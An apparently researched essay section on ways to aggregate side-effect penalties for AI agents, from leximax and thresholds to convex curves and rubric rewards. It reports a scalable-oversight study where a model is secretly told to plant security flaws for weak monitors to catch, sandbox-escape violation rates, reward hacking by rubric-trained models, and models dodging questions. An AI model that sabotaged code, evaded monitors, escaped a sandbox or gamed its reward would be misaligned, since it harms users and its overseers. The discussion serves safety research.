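A small error in estimating the worst effect can also change the results for all the effects ranked below it. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, found this when they applied the same ordering to a classifier's error rates on different groups of people. In their example, one classifier has error rates of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three groups, and another has slightly more than 0.5 on the first group, 0 on the second and 0.5 on the third. The exact rule picks the first classifier. But if the lowest achievable worst error is slightly overestimated, a random mixture of the two becomes acceptable, with error rates of about 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.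 The second-worst error has halved, while the third has risen from 0 to 0.25. Diana and colleagues avoid this instability by building some tolerance into their definition, which makes the rule more complicated.

Leximax is also hard to weigh against reward. If avoiding harm always comes first, the agent does nothing, since doing nothing has no effects. In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) expect any strict worst-case rule with dozens of objectives to lead to the same inaction, because almost every action is bad for at least one objective.

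A designer could instead turn leximax into a sum. With ten levels of severity and at most 999 effects per plan, this works if each level counts a thousand times as much as the one below. But if the task is worth 100 and a level-six harm carries a penalty of 1, a level-seven harm carries a penalty of 1,000, so the agent will never cause one. The penalty for a level-five harm is only 0.001, which will hardly affect the agent's choices. Choosing λ therefore amounts to little more than choosing a severity level.

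### Remembering the worst so far

An agent that tries to limit the worst harm of a whole run needs a record of past damage, as did the robot that had to choose between carpet and wall. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) includes the worst harm so far in the state and penalizes only the amount by which a new harm exceeds it. Harms of 3, 2 and 5 therefore bring penalties of 3, 0 and 2.

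They illustrate the need for memory with a two-step problem, which can be adapted to damage. Suppose a robot can either do a harm of size 3 for certain or take a gamble with a 10% chance of a harm of size 6 and a 90% chance of none. If its worst harm so far is 1, the certain option brings the maximum to 3, while the gamble gives an average maximum of 1.5, so it should gamble. If its worst harm so far is 4, the certain option leaves the maximum at 4, while the gamble raises the average to 4.2. It should then do the certain harm, even though the gamble's expected damage is only a fifth as large. The robot has to remember its worst harm because any further harm up to that size leaves the maximum unchanged.

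Discounting makes this worse. *To the Max* (2024) shows that if later steps count for less, the agent has to scale up the recorded maximum over time. At a discount factor of 0.99, if the agent does harm of size 1 at the start, a harm of up to about 2.7 a hundred steps later adds nothing to the penalty.

In *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid the extra memory by computing the maximum backwards. The worst effect from now on is the larger of the present effect and the worst that follows. This value leaves out the past, so a robot that relied on it alone would gamble in both cases. It would do worse by the maximum rule, but an old harm would not lead it to disregard new ones.

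Some harms depend on the peak rather than the total. Nägele and colleagues trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft without reaching speeds that could overheat it. Agents penalized for their top speed consistently balanced top speed and landing reward better than agents penalized for the sum of their squared speeds.

### Bad measurements and remote chances

Suppose a faulty sensor predicts that every route will cause damage of size 50 to a lamp. The sum rule adds 50 to every route's penalty, so their ranking stays the same. Under the maximum rule, every route scores 50, and the agent no longer has a reason to avoid smaller effects. Leximax would then compare the second-worst effects, but only if the false readings were exactly equal.

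When the designer judges actions by their worst possible outcome, a remote chance of disaster can count as much as a likely one. Almost any action could start a fire, so almost all actions tie. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* describes a version that breaks such ties by comparing how likely the worst outcome is. If two actions each have a 1% chance of the worst outcome, they still tie, even if the other 99% of cases end well for one and badly for the other.

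One reply is to cap severity. If nothing counts for more than 10, the sensor's false 50 distorts the balance between penalty and reward less. But a harm of size 10 then gets the same penalty as one of size 1,000, and once the agent has done the smaller one, the larger adds no penalty. The cap therefore brings back the rule's main defect for the gravest harms. It also doesn't help with the lamp, since a false 10 on every route still hides all smaller effects.

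The other reply is to take probability into account. The pessimistic criterion in *Using arguments for making decisions* (2012) uses the worst plausible consequence and ignores extremely unusual ones. A simpler method multiplies the size of each effect by its probability before taking the maximum. Either way, the designer gives up the guarantee against catastrophe. With multiplication, a one-in-a-million chance of an effect of size 1,000 scores 0.001, which is less than the score for a scratch of size 0.01 that is certain to happen.

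Multiplying size by probability before taking the maximum also hides risks that build up. Suppose a plan carries a thousand independent risks, each a 0.1% chance of an effect of size 5. Each risk scores 0.005, so the whole plan also scores 0.005, less than the scratch, even though the chance of at least one of these harms is 63%. Taking the worst effect in each outcome and then averaging across outcomes, weighted by probability, gives the plan a score of about 3.2. This reflects the risk much better, but an agent under this rule would still accept any one of the thousand risks to avoid a scratch.

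## Thresholds, counts and budgets

AI researchers use the word "threshold" for four different devices. A cutoff ignores every effect up to a set size τ (tau) and adds up the rest:

penalty = sum of all xᵢ larger than τ

A threshold count ignores the same small effects, but every larger one adds exactly 1:

penalty = number of xᵢ larger than τ

A budget sets no limit on any single effect and caps their total at B. The agent may carry out a plan only if

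x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ B

A safety-first ordering compares plans by their total harm H, but only until H is down to an acceptable level L. The agent looks for the smallest value of

max(H, L)

and if several plans tie, it takes the one with the highest reward.

With τ at 0.1 and both B and L at 8, the three plans from the earlier example fare as follows:

| Device | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
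| Cutoff | 0 | 5 | 4,900.1 |
| Threshold count | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Budget | rejected (10) | allowed (5) | rejected (4,900.1) |
| Safety-first ordering | 10 | 8 | 4,900.1 |

Plan A gets a perfect score under the cutoff and the count because none of its thousand effects reaches 0.1. The budget rules it out because those effects add up to 10. The ordering ranks A below B but doesn't forbid A. An agent that uses the ordering and can choose only between A and C will therefore carry out A, whereas an agent with a budget can do neither. If L rises to 12, A and B tie, and the agent takes whichever earns more.

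The cutoff and the count are applied to each effect separately. A million effects of size 0.09 would also pass, and an agent may gain by splitting a large harm into pieces of that size. A cutoff is exactly right only if effects below it do no harm, as toxicologists believe is true of small doses of some poisons.

A budget does add up small harms, but it doesn't penalize harm below the limit. After plan B, an agent with a budget of 8 has 3 units left, and it will use them up if that saves a second. The designer can discourage this by adding a small penalty λ for every unit.

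### Reasons to ignore small effects

A count needs a threshold above zero to work. With τ = 0, Arbital's point about gravity applies, and every action affects the same number of variables, N. The agent then maximizes reward − λN, and because λN is the same for every action, it chooses as if it had no penalty.

Testing might not reveal this. During training, an agent may have a crude model of the world in which most actions affect only a few things, so the penalty works. If the agent later learns enough physics to see that every action affects everything, every action's count rises to N and the penalty stops working. By then the agent may be too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

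A threshold solves the problem for distant atoms, which move by far less than any sensible τ, but not for the weather, because almost any action eventually moves most of the atmosphere by more than τ. Once an agent has pushed the count to its maximum this way, it has no reason to avoid causing a hurricane on purpose.

Thresholds are better at removing measurement noise. In the earlier example of a million variables that vary randomly by about 0.01, on average fewer than one crosses a cutoff of 0.05 by chance, so a real harm of size 5 is obvious. With a cutoff of 0.03, about 2,700 variables cross it and add almost 90 to the penalty, so the designer has to know the noise level fairly well. Either cutoff also removes real effects below it, including everything in plan A.

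Arbital suggests that an impact measure could alert an AI's operators to all the large effects of a plan, sorted by size, so that they can decide which to allow. A team can read a list of twenty effects but not a million, so the list needs a cutoff.

Finally, an auditor can check a clear limit. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, propose a separate limit for each kind of harm an AI agent might cause at a company. They argue that a sum would require an exchange rate between exposed customer records and dollars, and that no such rate is defensible. In their example, the limits for a customer-service agent are $2,500 of financial loss, 6 points on an index of data exposure and 6 on an index of compliance breaches. Each limit applies to the average over the worst sessions. The chance of an irreversible catastrophe must also stay below one in a thousand, however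 well the agent does on everything else. The company's treasury would be responsible for the first limit, its security chief for the second and its compliance department for the third.

The numbers are illustrative, and someone still has to choose the real ones. Separate limits also let a tiny difference in one measure decide the result. An agent at $2,499, 5.9 and 5.9 passes, while one at $2,501, 0 and 0 fails, although most people would prefer the second.

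### Safety first, up to a limit

An agent that always puts harm avoidance first does nothing, as the discussion of leximax showed. If the designer sets a level at which the agent is safe enough, the task can have some influence again. Researchers call this thresholded lexicographic ordering, because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the usual formula. That 2018 paper caps the agent's estimated value Qᵢ for each objective at a threshold τᵢ:

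capped value = min(τᵢ, Qᵢ)

The agent first compares actions by their value on the most important objective, capped at a threshold. Actions that reach the threshold tie, and the agent chooses between them using the next objective.

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021), in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, used this ordering for side effects. Their agents have one objective for the task and another for impact. The impact signal comes from a potential, a number Φ that the agent can compute from the state of its surroundings without a human-written list of harms. Φ is highest when the surroundings are as they were at the start. At each step from state s to state s′, the agent receives the change Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Without discounting, the intermediate potentials cancel and these changes add up to the final potential minus the initial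 one, so an agent that moves a chair and puts it back has a total impact of zero.

One of the test worlds shows why this is useful. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per move. It can go through some doors and leave them open (6 moves), go through and close them behind it (8 moves), or take a corridor around them (10 moves). The potential is 0 when all the doors are closed and −1 when any is open. If the agent has to finish with no impact, the 6-move route fails. The other two routes both finish with no impact, so the agent closes the doors and earns 42 instead of 40. If the signal had penalized every moment that a door stood open, the agent might have taken the corridor.

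After training, agents with a threshold on impact behaved as intended in this world and in three others with boxes or bottles. During training, however, they sometimes stopped doing anything useful. In one task, the agent had to deliver two bottles and might drop one at any step while carrying both. It also took some random actions to explore, which made a drop more likely. In some situations, every action that would finish the task seemed too risky. Since limiting impact took priority, no reward for delivering the bottles could outweigh that risk, and the agent stalled. It recovered only when it explored less and no longer got into those situations.

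Stopping is the right response if the limit is set correctly and the risk is real. Here the agent's own random actions caused part of the risk, so the limit blocked actions that a trained agent could have taken safely. A weighted sum would have let the agent continue, because the value of the delivery outweighs a small risk of breaking a bottle.

### Errors near the limit

Vamplew and colleagues also found that small errors in an agent's estimates can have large effects under this ordering. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, studied the problem in a game where a trader flies to another planet and back. The trader should take as little time as possible, provided that the whole trip succeeds at least 88% of the time. Five of the nine possible plans are:

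| Outward flight | Return flight | Chance of success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | 100% | 22 |
| Indirect | Direct | 90% | 19.9 |
| Direct | Indirect | 90% | 14.5 |
| Direct | Direct | 81% | 12.6 |
| Teleport | Indirect | 85% | 8.5 |

The best plan is to fly out directly and return indirectly. But if the agent overestimates the teleport plan's chance of success by three percentage points, that plan seems to meet the limit, and the agent chooses it because it is faster. The real failure rate then rises from 10% to 15%. Under a weighted sum, an error this small could only make the agent misrank two plans with nearly equal scores.

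A threshold can also lead to a worse plan if the agent applies it one step at a time. On the second planet, a direct return succeeds 90% of the time, which meets the 88% threshold, so the agent chooses it. It then has to take the indirect flight out, because two direct flights would succeed only 81% of the time. The agent ends up with the 19.9 plan instead of the 14.5 one, even if all its estimates are perfect. To avoid this, it would have to treat the permitted 12% chance of failure as a budget for the whole trip and decide how to divide it between the flights.

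Ding and colleagues tried several repairs, including a different reward and choosing whole routes instead of single flights, and found limitations in all of them. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) drops step-by-step comparison and gradually adjusts the agent's whole policy, in directions chosen to preserve the more important objectives. Its tests include cases that the older method had trouble with.

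### Task first, side effects second

The order can also be reversed. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) consider a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. If avoiding the rug takes ten times as long, the robot's owner may prefer a dirty rug. The robot therefore puts its task first, but the owner sets a slack, the most task reward the robot may give up to reduce side effects.

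In the earlier example where plan A earns 12 and plan B earns 10, an agent with a slack of 1 has to choose A. With a slack of 2 it can choose B, which does half as much total harm. With a slack of 12 it does nothing.

Slack is easier to set than λ because the owner only has to decide how much delay is tolerable, not how many minutes of delay are equivalent to harming a rug. But slack puts no limit on harm, because the robot carries out the least harmful plan within the slack even if that plan is terrible. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore restrict the method to side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic.

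### When the threshold is "can it be undone?"

Some designers set the threshold at irreversible acts. As the omelette example showed, the main weakness of this test is that it gives a broken egg and a burning kitchen the same penalty. Krakovna and colleagues explain that rewarding an agent for reversibility is equivalent to caring about only one future task, returning to the starting state. Breaking an egg already makes that task impossible, so a fire adds no further penalty, even though it would also rule out cooking, washing up and almost everything else people do in a kitchen. Their alternative gives every reachable goal some weight, so the fire gets a far larger penalty than the egg.

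The same test does not count effects that can be undone. Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2021), in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, point out that an agent can then repeat a reversible harm indefinitely. A robot that blocks a hospital corridor for a minute has done nothing irreversible, even if it does so every hour. A potential-based signal has a similar gap, because each return to the starting state cancels the measured impact.

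Burden and colleagues ran their own experiments in SafeLife, a set of simulated worlds with a graded measure of side effects. Colored cells live and die on a grid, and the score depends on how much the agent's presence changes the existing pattern of cells. In one example, the agent places a new cell next to a stable group, which then collapses. The score is 4/7 because four of the seven original cells are gone. A test of whether the agent had destroyed anything would give the same result for one lost cell as for seven.

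### Setting the penalty from a target rate

Designers often find it hard to choose λ, but they may know how often they are willing to see something go wrong. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, turn this acceptable rate into a penalty. Their method starts from a sum like the one in attainable utility preservation. Several overseers, which can be smaller AI models, score each action a and a cautious default action a₀. The penalty adds up the differences between their scores:

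penalty(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

The agent chooses the action with the highest value of its own score minus λ times this penalty. The new part is that λ changes after every action:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action was a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate, and η (eta) scales each adjustment. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and a clean action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen clean actions cancel one violation, so λ stays level when one action in twenty is a violation.

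The guarantee follows from adding up the adjustments. After t actions, λ has changed by η times the number of violations minus αt. But λ cannot rise forever. Above some level λ̄ the agent always takes the default action, which is safe by assumption, so λ can never exceed λ̄ by more than one adjustment. If λ started at λ₀, this gives

violations ≤ αt + (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1

Dividing by t shows that the violation rate approaches α or less as t grows, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

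Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each problem, each with a different amount of effort. Half of the time, it was secretly instructed to plant a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, reviewed the patches without knowing what flaws to expect. The default was the patch written with the least effort.

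| Setting | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method came close to its targets even with such weak overseers. But at a target of 5%, the system solved only half as many problems as it did without a penalty. Performance suffered less in a text-based adventure game. At a target of 15%, the agent committed ethical violations at a rate of 12.7% instead of 21.5% and earned about the same reward.

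The target works partly as a quota. λ falls a little after every clean action, so the system becomes more permissive until something goes wrong. In the software test, the loss was also a threshold count, so a flaw that let attackers run their own commands counted as 1, the same as a flaw that revealed too much in a log file.

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. For example, if λ̄ is 3, λ starts at 0 and η is 0.3, the guarantee permits 11 violations on top of the target rate. That many minor flaws hardly matter over thousands of actions, but even one catastrophe would be too many. The controller also becomes more cautious only after it observes a violation.

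### What a violation rate leaves out

Evaluations of AI models can also report threshold counts, such as the share of patches with a planted flaw or the share of test scenarios in which a model reaches outside its sandbox, a closed-off environment for running software.

Such a rate doesn't show how large the violations are or how often they recur within a scenario. A model that opens a single harmless file outside the sandbox in 31 of 1,000 scenarios would have the same 3.1% rate as one that uses an administrator's password fifty times in each of 31 scenarios.

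Nagaraj and Lee calculate how much repetition a rate would hide if harmful acts occurred independently and at a constant rate. Let x be the average number of harmful acts per episode. The actual number then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of no harmful act is e^(−x) and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−x). The expected number of harms is therefore larger than the chance of at least one by a factor of

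x / (1 − e^(−x))

When an episode averages one harmful act, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%. Anyone who reads this as an expected 0.632 harms has to multiply it by 1/0.632, or about 1.58, to get the true figure of 1.

The correction is small when violations are rare. Under the same assumptions, a rate of 3.1% means an average of 0.0315 violations per scenario, 1.6% more than the rate. A rate of 39% means an average of 0.494, or 27% more. A model at 39% is therefore about 12.6 times as bad as one at 3.1% when measured by the rate, but 15.7 times as bad when measured by the number of violations.

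Real violations are unlikely to be independent, since an agent that has found a way around a restriction will probably use it again. In general, the factor equals the average number of harms in episodes with at least one. If a model commits twenty violations in every episode where it commits any, the factor is 20, even if the rate is only 3.1%.

Multiplying the rate by a typical size can also underestimate the harm. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, an attack on the agent makes harmful acts more frequent, harder to undo and wider in reach at the same time. Multiplying the separate averages therefore gives an expected financial loss of $838 per session, less than half the true figure of $1,775. Attacks occurred in 3% of sessions and caused 98% of the worst 1%.

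The share of episodes with at least one harmful act becomes less informative as tasks get longer. If each step has an independent chance h of a harmful act, the chance of at least one in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. Over 20 steps, this is 18% for an agent with h at 1% and 64% for an agent with h at 5%. Over 500 steps, it is 99.3% and almost exactly 100%, although the first agent does 5 harmful acts on average and the second does 25.

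## Curved penalties between the sum and the maximum

A convex penalty is a compromise between the sum and the maximum. Every effect adds to the penalty, but large effects add disproportionately more. If the penalty squares each effect, for example, an effect of size 1 adds 1 and an effect of size 4 adds 16. The agent keeps a reason to avoid each further harm, which it can lose under the maximum rule. It will also do serious damage only to avoid a great many small harms, and the exact number depends on the curve.

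### Squares, exponentials, powers and the k largest

Suppose an agent can do either ten harms of size 1 or one harm of size 4.

| Rule | Ten harms of size 1 | One harm of size 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 4 |
| Root-sum-power, p = 1.5 | 4.6 | 4 |
| Root-sum-power, p = 2 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Squares | 10 | 16 |
| Exponentials (eˣ − 1) | 17.2 | 53.6 |
| Sum of the five largest | 5 | 4 |
| Sum of the three largest | 3 | 4 |
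| Maximum | 1 | 4 |

Under the root-sum-power rule, which some environmental indices also use, the ranking reverses when p is about 1.66. A high p gives nearly the same results as the maximum rule without its main defect, which is ignoring every harm except the largest. At p = 10, plans A, B and C from the first example score 0.02, 5 and 9.8, so the 999 extra harms in plan C still count.

With the outer root, an agent that has already done great damage is penalized less for further damage. After a harm of size 4, another of size 3 raises the root of the summed squares from 4 to 5. After a harm of size 40, the same second harm raises it by only 0.11. This is a milder form of the problem with the maximum rule. The sum of squares without the root avoids it, because the second harm adds 9 in both cases.

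An exponential penalty adds e^(tx) − 1 for each effect of size x, where t sets the steepness. When t is very small, this is close to tx, so the rule ranks plans almost as the sum does. When t is large, the biggest effect dominates the total. In the example, the ranking reverses when t is about 0.51. Exponentials also grow much faster than squares. At t = 1, one effect of size 10 outweighs 12,800 effects of size 1, whereas under squares it equals only 100 of them.

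Convex penalties also reduce the noise problem. In the earlier example of a million slightly noisy variables, the squared noise adds up to about 100, but chance moves that total by only 0.14, while a real harm of size 5 adds 25.

The sum of the k largest effects takes a different approach. It counts the k worst effects in full and ignores the rest, so k = 1 gives the maximum and k = n gives the sum. It is easy to explain to an operator, who can simply read a list of the ten worst things an agent did. The limits that Nagaraj and Lee place on the average over an agent's worst sessions have the same form, with sessions as the items. The rule also equals the smallest value, over all choices of a cutoff τ, of

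kτ + Σ max(xᵢ − τ, 0)

The best τ is the k-th largest effect. At that cutoff, the second term adds up how far the larger effects exceed τ, and kτ adds back the part of the k largest effects that lies below τ. This form is convenient for optimization because the computer can adjust τ along with the plan without sorting the effects.

However, the sum of the k largest harms still leaves out all the smaller ones, as the maximum rule does. With k = 10, plan C scores 49.1, and its other 990 harms add nothing. Plan A still looks better than plan B unless k is at least 500, when the two tie.

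### When further harm matters less

A concave penalty gives small harms more weight relative to large ones, the opposite of a convex penalty. Under a square root, ten harms of size 1 score 10 and one harm of size 4 scores 2. Plan A, with its thousand tiny effects, scores 100, while plan B scores only 2.2.

Counting each further side effect for less can be right when each one does less harm than the last. If an agent posts a company's password on a public website, the first copy does most of the damage, and a second copy elsewhere adds little. A car with two flat tires is hardly less useful than a car with one. Relative reachability already discounts later breakages this way in the room full of vases.

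A concave penalty, such as the square root of the total harm, is suitable only when the harms fall on the same thing and each adds less damage than the last. If an agent leaks the passwords of a thousand different people, the later leaks do about as much damage as the earlier ones, so taking the square root greatly understates the total. A concave penalty also gives the agent little reason to stop once it has started. With a square root, raising an effect from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the penalty, but raising it from 100 to 101 adds only about 0.05. An agent that must do some damage will therefore tend to concentrate it on whatever it has already damaged most.

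### Soft maximin in four gridworlds

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, tested curves as an alternative to thresholds. They wanted an agent to give priority to whichever objective was doing worst without ignoring the others. Their functions apply to scores, so positive numbers are good and negative ones bad. The most successful, SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion), uses a logarithm for gains and an exponential for losses:

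f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

The agent sums f(x) over its objectives, so a gain of 3 adds 1.4 to the total and a loss of 3 subtracts 19.1. The paper's other main function, SEBA (squared error based alignment), leaves the task score unchanged and replaces the safety score x, which should never be above zero, with −x².

The test worlds came from Vamplew and colleagues' study of threshold agents. Two of them, Doors and Breakable Bottles (the bottle delivery task), appeared in the discussion of thresholds. In Unbreakable Bottles, the agent can pick a dropped bottle up again. In Sokoban, as in Krakovna and colleagues' gridworld, a box blocks the way and the agent should not push it into a corner. Smith and colleagues trained each agent for 5,000 episodes and repeated every experiment 100 times. They graded the agents with a separate score that, for example, deducted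 50 points for each bottle left on the floor.

The threshold agent eventually learned all four tasks, so the comparison concerns average scores during training, when an agent is still making mistakes:

| World | SFELLA | Threshold agent | Plain sum | SEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable Bottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 | 1.43 |
| Unbreakable Bottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 | 28.71 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 | −0.48 |
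| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 | −14.98 |

SFELLA's clearest win was in Breakable Bottles, where the threshold agent sometimes stalled. SFELLA always gives the task some weight, so it kept learning. To test whether smoothness was the reason, Smith and colleagues rounded the safety values to increasingly coarse steps before applying the curve. SFELLA's score fell from 6.6 with steps of 0.01 to 4.1 with steps of 1 and 1.4 with steps of 100.

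In Sokoban, SFELLA did badly even after training, averaging 4.36. An agent scores 40 if it takes the safe route and −4 if it pushes the box into the corner. The average would be exactly 4.36 if 19 of the 100 trained agents took the safe route and 81 pushed the box into the corner.

In the Doors world, SFELLA's caution came mainly from the logarithm it applies to the task score. Leaving the doors open earns 44 on the task and −1 on safety, and closing them earns 42 and 0. Under the plain sum, the agent leaves them open, because that scores 43 against 42. SEBA gives the same result, because the square of 1 is still 1. Under SFELLA, leaving them open scores ln 45 − 1.72, or 2.09, and closing them scores ln 43, or 3.76, so the agent closes them. The exponential only raised the safety loss from 1 to 1.72, while the logarithm shrank the two-point gain from leaving the doors open to less than 0.05.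 The agent mainly needed a weaker incentive to save time, which a designer could also have produced by giving safety more than twice its weight in the plain sum.

Changing the scale of the safety signal changed the order of the agents. These are the scores in Breakable Bottles:

| Safety signal multiplied by | SFELLA | Threshold agent | Plain sum | SEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.38 | 1.46 | 1.47 | 1.33 |
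| 0.1 | 1.88 | 1.41 | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 4.44 | −0.22 | 5.61 | 6.32 |
| 100 | −3.49 | −0.48 | 6.05 | 2.22 |

SFELLA was far ahead at the original scale, SEBA was best at ten times that scale, and the plain sum was best and SFELLA worst at a hundred times. In Sokoban, multiplying the signal by ten raised SFELLA's score from −10.29 to 10.92, slightly above the threshold agent's. Much of the apparent difference between rules therefore comes from the choice of scale, and the original scale happened to suit SFELLA in one world and the threshold agent in another.

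SEBA was also handicapped by the safety signal in these worlds, which measures a change in potential and so is positive when the agent picks up a dropped bottle. Because squaring removes the sign, the formula, taken literally, penalizes an agent as much for repairing damage as for causing it. SEBA needs a signal that is never positive and measures how much damage currently exists.

The agent's performance also depends on where in the learning process the designer applies the curve. In the main experiment, Smith and colleagues applied it to the agent's estimates of its total reward on each objective. When they applied it to each reward as it arrived, SFELLA lost its advantage in Breakable Bottles and did much worse than the threshold agent in Doors.

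None of these worlds involves a choice like the one between plan A and plan B. Each agent traded one task score against one safety score, so the results don't show how a curved penalty should weigh a thousand small harms against one large one.

### Many cheap items against one that matters

A closer test comes from medical advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes language models trained on rubrics, or checklists of criteria. A second model judges each answer against every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the verdicts. The criteria measure merits rather than harms, but the same question arises because a model may be able to make up for one grave fault, such as missing an emergency, with many minor points.

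The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in this way. Its score on the kind of checklist it was trained on rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on criteria written by practicing physicians and kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In one case the trained model wrote more than 2,000 characters before it mentioned calling an ambulance. Told only "My baby has a fever," it wrote over 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

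Editing answers from the untrained model showed why. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase moved the reward by about one point, so the effect of deleting the key advice was no larger than noise.

Applying a curve to each verdict separately could not have fixed this, because each verdict is either 0 or 1 and a curve could only change that item's weight. The researchers instead sorted the same criteria, word for word, into groups and gave credit for a group only if every criterion in it was met. This recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria, while shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none.

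The grouped rule takes the minimum within each group and sums across groups. Suppose a group has five criteria, and the model meets each of the first four half of the time, independently of the others. Meeting the fifth earns, on average, a sixteenth of the group's credit. If the model meets each of the first four 90% of the time, meeting the fifth earns about two thirds. The model therefore gains much more from completing a nearly finished group than from earning isolated easy points.

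The full method, ProRubric, also gives each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on the checklist, better than the plain sum on both. Its score on the physicians' criteria was still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The plain sum was not harmful in creative and other writing tasks, where two AI judges almost always preferred the model trained with it to the untrained one.

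*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a blunter method, which keeps the weighted sum but sets the whole reward to zero if the answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Minor criteria then affect the reward only for answers that pass this test. The designer has to decide beforehand which criteria are essential, which is much easier for a medical checklist than for side effects that nobody has thought of.

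### Curved rewards in language-model training

Companies often train language models on several rewards at once, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) reports that nearly all earlier work added these rewards linearly, and it uses the root-sum-power rule instead. Because rewards measure benefits rather than harms, p must be below 1 to favor the weakest objective, and at p = −∞ only the lowest reward counts. Suppose one model scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on harmlessness, and another scores 0.45 on both. With equal weights of one half, the first model wins by 0.5 to 0.45 at p = 1 but loses by 0.4 to 0.45 at p = 0.5.

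Skalse and Abate proved that no single ordinary reward can express such a ranking of expected totals. Xiong and Singh use a series of weighted sums instead. They define a target region where the curved score is high enough, find the direction from the model's current rewards to the nearest point in that region, and use that direction to weight an ordinary sum. They then repeat this with new weights. Once there is a separate model for each objective, a practical version needs almost no further training.

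Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, took a simpler approach and bent the reward itself. In economics, the Inada conditions describe a person for whom bread is extremely valuable when there is none and worth less and less as it becomes plentiful. Their transformation gives a reward r a similar shape around a threshold τ. With the settings they chose, it is

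ln(r − τ + 1) if r > τ

2 × (r − τ) otherwise

This curve resembles SFELLA for gains but is linear below the threshold. A reward of −6 is twice as bad as −3, so the curve distinguishes bad answers from good ones without giving the worst answers extra weight.

They applied the transformation to the harmlessness reward used to train Gemma 2B, a small Google model, left the helpfulness reward unchanged, and compared the result with a model trained on the plain sum. A larger model judged the answers. On harmlessness, 55% of the comparisons were ties, and the model trained with the curved reward won 75% of the rest. On helpfulness, it won 52% of the comparisons that were not ties. The plain-sum model had learned to pad its answers to score well; for example, when asked what makes up a culture besides food, it repeatedly said that it was not a doctor.

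It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from curvature. The plain sum gave both rewards equal weight, so a larger weight on harmlessness might have achieved some of the same gain. The results also depended heavily on the settings. Without the logarithm, the model won 65% of untied comparisons on harmlessness and 60% on helpfulness. Without the doubled penalty for harmful answers, it won only 7% on helpfulness because it started dodging questions. That is odd, since a smaller penalty should have made it less evasive. Like the gridworlds, the experiment combined only two rewards.

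A designer can sometimes derive the curve instead of choosing it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) considers a case where the true reward r for an answer is uncertain, for example because several reward models disagree. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually includes a penalty with weight β that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. Under pessimistic assumptions, the best reward to train on is

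−β × ln(average of e^(−r/β))

If four reward models score an answer 1 and a fifth scores it −3, the average is 0.2 and the worst score is −3. The formula gives about 0.06 at β = 10, −1.5 at β = 1 and −2.8 at β = 0.1. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the result is the average minus the variance divided by 2β. So β, which the designer has already set for another reason, also determines the curvature. But the formula combines different estimates of a single reward, of which at most one is right, so it doesn't justify using the same curve for many harms that all happen.

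### Units and items

A designer who uses a sum or the root-sum-power rule can change the unit in which all effects are measured and adjust λ to match. With an exponential penalty, changing the unit can change which outcome scores worse. In the table at the start of this section, one harm of size 4 scored 53.6 and ten harms of size 1 scored 17.2. If the designer switches to a unit ten times as large, the sizes become 0.4 and 0.1, and the scores become 0.49 and 1.05. The ten small harms now score worse than the large one, although the harms themselves are the same, and no value of λ can reverse this.

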